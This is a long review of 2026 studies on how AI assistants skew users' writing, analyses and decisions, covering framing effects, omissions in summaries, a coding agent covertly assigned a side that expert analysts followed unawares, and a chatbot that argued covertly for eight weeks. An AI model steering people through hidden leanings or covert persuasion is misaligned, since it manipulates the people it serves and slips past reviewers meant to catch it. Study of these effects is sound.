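When an assistant edits a user's writing, what it emphasises or omits can change her argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 randomly given access to GPT-4o Mini, 28 used it lightly, for example to look things up. Among heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them.

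Participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, which could explain some of the difference. But if the assistant did cause the difference, neutrality serves the user badly here, because an essay that takes no side fails a writer who wanted to defend one.

The evidence on editing avoids this problem because it starts from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models made larger changes than the students, whose changes had gone in various directions, and mostly in the same direction as one another, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

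One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but that America was still not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason and removed the "perhaps". Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in their favour. GPT-5 Mini's general edit kept the benefits and the conclusion but replaced all four objections, including the harm to other industries, with a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed regulation.

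These examples are more convincing than the large-scale measurements. Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes of meaning by turning each essay into a list of numbers and comparing the numbers before and after editing, but such comparisons also pick up changes in style. For example, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent in general edits, which would change an essay's numbers somewhat even if its argument stayed the same.

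Abdulhai and colleagues' study of peer reviews shows how an assistant can influence a judgment without altering anyone's text. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, may not use AI to write their reviews, but detection software classed 21 per cent of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. The study compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human and one AI-generated review. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely than AI to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 per cent more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84 per cent more likely to comment on scalability, meaning whether a method still works on larger problems. According to the abstract, AI scores were a full point higher, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

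These criteria are all reasonable. A reviewer who asks an assistant to review a paper has not chosen between them, so the assistant follows its own habits, which favour a paper with reproducible results and muddled prose over a clear one with results that are hard to repeat. The comparison depends on detection software that can misclassify reviews, but because it matches reviews by paper, the result can't be due to AI reviewers receiving different papers.

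### The user's own wording

The user's wording can also affect the angle of an answer. People tend to choose a sure option when a description stresses what they will keep, and to gamble when it stresses what they will lose. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether models do the same (*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*). In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. The loss version describes the safe programme as one in which 400 people die for certain. The other three scenarios involved a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire.

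The table shows how often each model chose the safe option. The last column gives the results when the model could first read four of seven information cards on matters such as cost and timing.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
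| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

One row is off by a point because Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding. Without cards, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points. The cards seem to help five of the six models, but most of the details on them counted against the gamble, so the models may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to wording.

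All six models answered without reasoning first, which limits what the result shows about the newest assistants. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were largely insensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive to the wording than the 360 people who made the same choices.

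However, reasoning seems to reduce framing effects less in advice than in gambles. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal claim. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60 per cent chance of success or a 40 per cent chance of no success. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues place among the reasoning models insensitive to framing, changed its recommendation about as often as the average. Advice probably differs from gambles because a model can calculate which gamble pays more, but no calculation settles whether a 60 per cent chance is good enough to change careers.

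Complete reversals from "yes" to "no" were rare, at 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the hopeful wording to "no" under the other wording. This still matters to the person asking, because an answer that left the decision to her becomes one that advises against going ahead. In a smaller test, restating the probability in a standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Unlike most of the remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried, this removes the cause of the difference.

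Stories are harder to standardise than probabilities. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) described the same case in terms of different values. For example, they recast "a post with harmful ideology" as either a post unsafe for people or a contested idea open to debate. This changed the decisions of three small models in 36 to 47 per cent of cases on average, compared with 18 to 22 per cent when the researchers only paraphrased the text. A user describing a dispute with her neighbour will nearly always frame it in terms of her own values, so an assistant that adopts her wording also adopts some of her judgement about the dispute.

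### What the reader never sees

Omissions are harder to study than emphasis because an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes a test that changes the source instead. To check whether a summary reflects the €280 refund, a tester would change that figure in the source and measure how much the probability the model assigns to the summary falls. The drop should be large if the summary mentions the refund and close to zero if it doesn't. In a test with 80 pairs of summaries, this method ranked a summary that covered the fact above one that omitted it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

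The tester still has to know which fact to look for. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) makes the same point about products. An audit that lists only the brands an assistant recommended will miss the others, so the auditor needs a list of brands from another source.

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results. In the version of ChatGPT for software developers, a search returned about 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three. The uncited pages may still have influenced the answer, but the user can't check them. ChatGPT and Gemini shared no source website in 76.7 per cent of comparisons on the same question.

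Much of this omission is haphazard. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only about 18 per cent of all the products named appeared in both answers, although inconsistent product names make this figure too low. A phone missing from one answer may well appear in the next, which harms manufacturers less than consistent omission would, but most shoppers ask once. ChatGPT also expressed a personal preference in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini. ChatGPT therefore combined the strongest emphasis with the least stable selection, and a shopper who read "my pick" would have no reason to suspect that asking again might produce a different one.

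AI systems favour some news sources more systematically. Carragher and Carley (2026) found in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* that AI citations were more concentrated on a few news sites than web traffic was. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each site's percentage share. Four sites with 25 per cent each score 2,500, while one site with 70 per cent and three with 10 each score 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. That was the largest ratio they found between the scores for AI citations and web traffic, and the smallest was 1.23. The systems also tended to cite a country's state-controlled media when the question was in that country's language. That is hard to explain by reliability, though concentration could be harmless if the systems were choosing the most reliable outlets.

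Summaries can also leave out opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions that Americans had written on ten public questions. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views, as measured by a scoring model trained on 3,600 human assessments of such summaries. That model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that AI summaries of debates left out speakers depending on when they spoke, in which language and for which party. Restructuring the task fixed the timing problem but not the language problem.

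In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. They grouped participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups that each answer represented well. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1; an answer that represented two of five groups well would score 0.4.

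Models can do better when the request is more precise. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports that current models summarise a particular political perspective with strong coverage and faithfulness when the user has chosen which one to present. A user's stated belief can also narrow an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the user had stated a belief.

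There is little evidence on omitted policy options, such as the rival bill on car standards. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models would not or could not present arguments for authoritarian positions, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism. But failing to argue for a position on request is different from leaving a workable policy out of an answer. To measure such omissions, a researcher would need a list of the serious options on each question, and people would disagree about what belongs on it.

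### Every answer leaves something out

No answer can include everything. A complete account of the carbon tax would be longer than the bill itself, and Lieber's housekeeper found that spelling out an errand never ends. A developer could give this as a good reply to the complaint that something is missing, but it doesn't explain why the assistant left out the refund and kept the price of petrol, since an equally short answer could have included either.

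Some selections can therefore be better than others, even though all are incomplete. One way to compare them is to ask what a missing fact would have changed. Leaving out the refund could turn a household that would gain from the tax against it, while leaving out the name of the minister who proposed the tax does the reader no harm. The effect also depends on the reader, since a driver in a remote village needs fact 5 more than someone living next to a railway station.

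The reason for an omission matters too. A summariser may fairly drop a speaker for repeating what others had said, but not for speaking in the middle of the debate, which has nothing to do with what the reader wants to know. A bad method can still pick the important speakers by luck in one summary, so the fault shows up only across many debates, or when a tester moves a speech without changing it and the summary then leaves it out.

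Uneven standards are a related fault. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists ways to slant an answer by selection, including dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits. A short answer about one party's tax may reasonably leave out the refund if space is tight, but lack of space doesn't explain the omission if the same assistant mentions the refund whenever the other party proposes the tax.

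Adding more views to an answer doesn't always improve it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for judging a set of views. Coverage is the share of the views people support or find defensible that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support or find defensible. Suppose there are five defensible views of the carbon tax. An answer that gives two of them has 40 per cent coverage and 100 per cent validity. An answer that gives all five and adds five that nobody supports or finds defensible has full coverage but only 50 per cent validity, and the reader has to work out which half to take seriously.

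*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) counts false balance as a failure alongside omission and euphemism. An answer can leave out the central fact by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict", or include too much by giving equal space to people who deny the genocide.

Both measures need a reference list of views, which somebody has to draw up. It is also disputable whether a summary should give each view space in proportion to its support. If 5 people in 100 oppose a plan, a proportional 100-word summary would spend five words on their reasons, which is too few to explain any of them. Giving them thirty words would explain their case but make it look more popular than it is. A summariser can avoid some of this difficulty by stating the numbers, so that readers don't have to judge an argument's support by the space it gets.

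A neutral tone is a poor guide to which selection of viewpoints is better. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Poole-Dayan and colleagues' finding that models covering more viewpoints tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. An answer can sound balanced because it omits the views that would make it uncomfortable to read.

Perhaps the main difference between a tolerable omission and a bad one is whether the reader can tell that something was left out. If the assistant adds "a rival bill would tighten standards for new cars instead" to its account of the tax, those ten words explain almost nothing about the bill, but the reader can now ask about it or complain that it deserved more space.

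## Do people notice and correct the assistant's lean?

Defaults can do harm even when users are able to change them, though people often argue otherwise. To change one, a user has to notice that the assistant made a choice, know that there was an alternative, and take the trouble to switch. Suppose an assistant is about to buy non-refundable tickets to Berlin for 100 travellers who would all prefer refundable ones. If half of them notice what they are getting, half of those know that the airline sells refundable fares, and half of those ask for one, only 12 or 13 get the ticket they wanted. They also have to do all this before the assistant pays, because they can't get their money back afterwards.

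Some defaults are easy to notice and correct. A user who asks for a summary and gets bullet points sees the format immediately, knows she could have paragraphs instead, and can get them within seconds. Correction is less reliable when the assistant makes the choice in a step the user doesn't look at, or when she has no view of her own to compare with the assistant's. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a traveller who never complains about her ticket may not have noticed the assistant's choice or may not mind it.

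### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Statistical work involves many choices that readers of the final report barely see. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

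In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of measures such as drugs or subsidies. The task concerned an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service or stop it. The analysis required five decisions, and a competent person could defend either option in each. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

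| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | by how they changed before and after enrolling | directly, adjusting for other differences between them |
| Which farms to cover | those that enrolled | the whole membership |
| How to weight farms | all equally | by how much they produce |
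| What to recommend | extend the service | stop it |

According to Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

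On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They therefore chose an option roughly 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 if the lean had no effect. But the four earlier choices largely determined the result. The board wanted a rise of about 3 to 4 per cent in productivity, which it had not defined, and each choice could move the estimate by several points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

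Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5 per cent and each of the four choices moves it up or down by one point. The sixteen possible combinations give results from −0.5 to 7.5 per cent, with five clearly above the board's threshold, five clearly below it and six right on it. The real figures were surely less regular. Still, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or stop the service from the four coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They treat this analysis as exploratory. If it holds up, an analyst can think hard about her recommendation and still have it mostly settled by a definition of productivity she accepted earlier without much thought.

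### What the analysts noticed

The analysts noticed the decisions and accurately recalled most of them afterwards, but they missed the lean. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent a position, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

The analysts also rarely looked for the alternative. Cornelißen reports that the agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option, and that on 39 per cent of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked what else was possible. On 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had stated one. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change.

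Some analysts had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. This is the most striking figure in the trial, but also one of the weaker ones because it probably rests on few cases. The 50 analysts made 200 of these decisions in total. If they had taken a side first in about a quarter of them, and the agent was randomly assigned to disagree in half of those, the 60 per cent is based on only about 25 cases.

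Part of the reason may be that people don't expect to change a machine's position by arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many participants thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

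After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

A person who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason and usually won't add who suggested it. This need not be self-deception, because if she heard a good argument and accepted it, the reason is now hers. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The bigger problem is that a manager who reads these answers to find out how far the agent shaped the work would learn almost nothing, which is why Turner doubts that asking people how much they relied on AI gives a full picture.

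People also leave out other influences when they explain their judgments. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted it, but the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

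Expertise doesn't seem to have helped the analysts much either. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed all but a large difference between novices and veterans. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. All 50 were new to farming, whereas an agronomist might have had firm views on yield.

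### Was it a mistake to follow?

Nobody in the trial got a wrong answer by following the agent, since both options were defensible. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests.

Following the agent may even have been wise. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. But the 55 per cent is only six people, and 新智元 reports that the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may also have differed in skill.

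The board is the one with reason to complain, because it paid for an expert's judgment and, on most points, got a random choice. It could accept this if the choice were random for each adviser independently, since a hundred cooperatives would then use a mixture of methods that someone could compare. But in ordinary use the agent's choices are not random. Without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If analysts followed that agent as often as they followed the assigned one, about 86 of 100 teams would measure productivity in the same way, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

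Anthropic raised this possibility when it published a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, warning that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. The trial supports the first half of that worry better than the second. Its agent was told to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent, and an agent that mentions a method without pressing for it might have less influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also used a single task with artificial data, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun.

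### Reviewers who find nothing wrong

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, give reason to doubt that the people who usually check an analyst's work would notice a lean she missed. They took four questions on which researchers disagree, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for people, and gave each one to AI agents with opposing beliefs. Every agent received the same data, a short paragraph stating its belief, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report.

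Agents with opposing beliefs reached different and often opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers who had analysed the same survey. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as they chose what to try next. For example, two agents found the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration instructions accepted it as a finding, while the one with pro-immigration instructions attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Either step is reasonable, but such choices added up over ten rounds, and at the end each agent tended to report a model that suited its belief.

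A model from another company judged that 137 of the 160 reports had no major error of method. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, three to each, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so these verdicts are less reliable than they look. But reports from the opposing camps passed the AI review at similar rates, so sloppier work on one side doesn't explain the disagreement.

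The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, which is roughly what a reader of a published paper sees. They didn't see the 99 models the agent had tried and dropped. A review of this kind can catch mistakes, but not a lean in how the agent chose among sound methods.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a result with the others that sound methods could have produced. They had agents with positive, negative and neutral starting points analyse the immigration data, and kept the 4,392 models that passed review. For any published result, they then calculate

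*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of models with a result at or below it, share at or above it).

One human analysis that found a strong negative effect had an *m* of 0.03, meaning that about 1.5 per cent of the agents' models found an effect at least that negative. If human researchers had picked at random among sound analyses, 5 per cent of their results would have had an *m* below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5 per cent, and 40 per cent among statistically significant results.

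The whole comparison cost about $100, which is cheap for a journal or a developer. Its weakness is that the agents supply the methods used as the standard, so any method they miss is left out. The 91 per cent result suggests that agents left to themselves come up with much the same methods. Miao and colleagues reduce this risk by giving agents opposing beliefs, and a second company's agents produced very similar values of *m*.

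The experiment is less informative about everyday use because the experimenters assigned each agent its belief. It does show that an outsider can learn little about an agent's lean by inspecting its finished work. A lean is similarly hard to detect in a hotel list or a tax summary.

### Doctors who changed the advice

People sometimes correct an AI system. Doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often have to decide quickly how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians several difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 treatments, all of which a panel of five specialists had already rated. An AI system advised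 on all but one of the cases. The system, which was not a chatbot, looked up similar earlier patients and ranked treatments by how many of those patients had died.

Each physician randomly received one of three kinds of advice. The last column gives the estimated share of cases in which she would have chosen a top-rated treatment by always following the system's advice.

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | If she had always followed the advice |
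|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The system did well on patients in general but poorly on hard cases like these, and physicians who saw its single recommendation did much better than the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, for example accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. They made such changes less often when the advice was good. Sivaraman and colleagues call this pattern "advice adaptation". Some physicians said the recommendation made them look at the patient again, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

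Beating 31.8 per cent does not show that physicians overcame bad advice, because unaided physicians chose well 47.1 per cent of the time. The advantage of the single recommendation over no advice could be due to chance. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent without it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. They corrected the advice in some cases and followed it uncritically in others.

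Showing more options didn't help, which suggests that a list isn't a neutral alternative to a recommendation. Physicians shown two or three options chose one of them 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for unaided physicians, and whether the options were good or poor made no clear difference. Some were frustrated by conflicting suggestions given with similar confidence.

Unlike the analysts, the physicians could check the advice against the patient's blood pressure, history and test results, and some treatments were better than others, at least in the panel's judgment. An analyst choosing between yield per hectare and yield for money spent has no comparable evidence that she is on the wrong track. The physicians also had to select a treatment themselves, so the system's recommendation never took effect by default. Behaviour on a busy ward could well differ, because the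 participants were mostly academics who had agreed to take part in a study of AI, and they spent a median of 106 seconds on each case.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Political opinions were much harder to change by stealth. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the same chatbot without this modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

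The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people into openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

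The large figure fits other evidence on open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. They traced the advantage to the amount of information the systems could supply quickly. A remark worked into a conversation about something else can't include much information, which may partly explain why the covert version did so little. The effect of an open conversation does fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift still present a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than covert argument achieved.

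The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so someone who used it for recipes and homework may have seen very few of the arguments. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The experiment therefore rules out a covert effect close in size to the open one, but perhaps not an effect two or three times its small estimate. It also doesn't show what happens over years. A shift of 1 point every eight weeks would add up to more than 6 points in a year if it continued, but it might just as well stop.

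The chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people in opposite directions, whereas an assistant with a fixed lean would push everyone the same way. A shift of one percentage point among a million users is ten thousand people, enough to matter in a close vote.

### Why the analysts moved and the voters hardly did

An obvious explanation is that the analysts had no settled view and the voters did. Few people have long-held views on how to weight farms, but views on taxes or trade are tied to a person's job, party and friends. The cafeteria argument likewise applied only where the customer had not made up her mind. The analysts who chose a side and then switched don't fit this explanation neatly, but they had formed their opinion minutes earlier, about a statistical method for an invented cooperative, and it was probably easier to give up than an opinion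 on economic policy.

The assistant's influence also depends on what happens when the person does nothing. If an analyst doesn't object, the agent writes the code using its own method, whereas the chatbot has to persuade a voter to change her opinion.

The two experiments also hid different things. The covert chatbot slipped its arguments into conversations about other matters. The coding agent argued openly for its option during a discussion of that decision, and only the coin flip behind it was secret. In this respect it was closer to the chatbot that moved people by 21 points. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference in politics. Models instructed to argue a side moved people's views, while the same models' ordinary informational answers had no measurable effect.

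On this reading, the booking assistant is like the coding agent. The traveller has asked it to act, has no strong view on most of the open points, and gets its choice unless she intervenes. The user who wants an account of the carbon tax is in a different position. If she already has a firm opinion, the order of the facts probably won't change it much. If the tax is new to her, Velez and colleagues' result doesn't apply to her, since their chatbot argued against views that people already held. She may be more like an analyst who has never thought about how to measure yield.

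None of these experiments followed people who delegated the same kind of task for months, and the coding trial lasted about an hour. Regular users might learn an assistant's habits and start to correct them, or they might check less as they come to trust it. Which happens probably depends on whether the default causes problems they notice. A traveller whose assistant keeps booking 6 a.m. flights will soon tell it to stop. But if it keeps choosing the same one of three similar airlines, her trips go fine and she has no reason to ask why.

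## Can the assistant avoid deciding by asking the user?

The assistant can ask the user a clarifying question about an open point before or during the task. The question shows her that there is a choice to make and leaves the decision to the person who pays for the ticket and takes the flight. The assistant then no longer has to work out what the average traveller would want. Lieber's servant could likewise have asked the housekeeper which cut of meat she wanted. But answering questions about all eight points would have saved her little effort compared with going to the butcher herself.

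### When a question is worth a minute

The usual rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the trouble it would cause, exceeds the trouble of interrupting the user. Suppose an assistant has a 30 per cent chance of misreading a request, and the user would need 20 minutes to fix the mistake. Guessing would lose her 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. Answering a question takes her one minute, so asking saves five minutes on average, provided her answer settles the matter. With these times, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20.

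Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and works out how well its best action would do on average if it acted now. It then works out how well it would do if it heard each possible answer first:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

In the example, V(now) is −6 minutes and V is 0 after either answer, so the question is worth 6 minutes and takes one minute. A question is worth nothing if the assistant would do the same whatever the answer. There is no point in asking a traveller about legroom if every flight has the same seats, even if the traveller has strong views on it.

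Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In one, the model was given five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's own probability estimates. If the model is overconfident in its reading of a request, it will put the chance of a mistake near zero and won't ask.

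### Five questions about a flight

Suppose a question about the Berlin booking takes one minute of the traveller's time, and the assistant converts lost money and annoyance into minutes too. The figures are invented, but the ranking seems plausible for someone who has to get to a meeting.

| Open point | Chance that a guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against time | 40% | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
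| Refundability | 20% | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Departure airport | 10% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Emissions | 20% | 4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Airline | 10% | 3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |

The assistant should ask about the top three and guess the other two. The result for emissions is based on a guess of four minutes for the traveller's own regret, but other people bear most of the harm. Someone who included that harm would ask about emissions, or would book the cleanest flight without asking.

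The assistant may be able to look up the departure airport. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search the user's records, ask her, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. If there is an even chance that her emails mention a preferred airport, and each search finds an existing mention half the time, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has 10. At some point, asking her is better than searching again. They also show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the user can answer while it works. When several agents share one user, the best order for their questions depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each one separately won't find it.

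Their model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct, but records can mislead. If the assistant booked the traveller's last three trips from the nearest airport by default, her emails will show a preference she never expressed.

### What agents recover by asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps an agent to ask the user questions. They took well-specified tasks from three existing tests of AI agents, covering tool use, code repair and office work in a simulated company, and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. The deleted information could be the goal, a limit such as a budget, the data source, or some background knowledge. They ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the deletions mattered, and kept 285 versions. Agents then tried these with and without being able to question a simulated user, who would reveal only the deleted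 information.

The table shows the tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent managed it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved, full request | Solved, details deleted | Solved, deleted but may ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
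| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the loss caused by the deletions. GPT-5.2 asked the most and gained less than half as much per question as the others. In the simulated company, asking added only 4 to 7 points. On code repair, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69 to 91 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Agents also respond to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions, or that she was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 and 16.7 points respectively. So an agent can roughly follow the rule of asking only when the answer is worth the interruption, if somebody tells it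 how much an interruption matters to the user.

These tasks are unusually well suited to asking questions, because each is missing a fact that the simulated user always knows and is always available to supply. A real traveller may have no view about refunds until the assistant asks.

### When the answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested whether it matters when an agent asks the user a question. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' tasks, stopped the agents from asking, and supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the usual number of steps.

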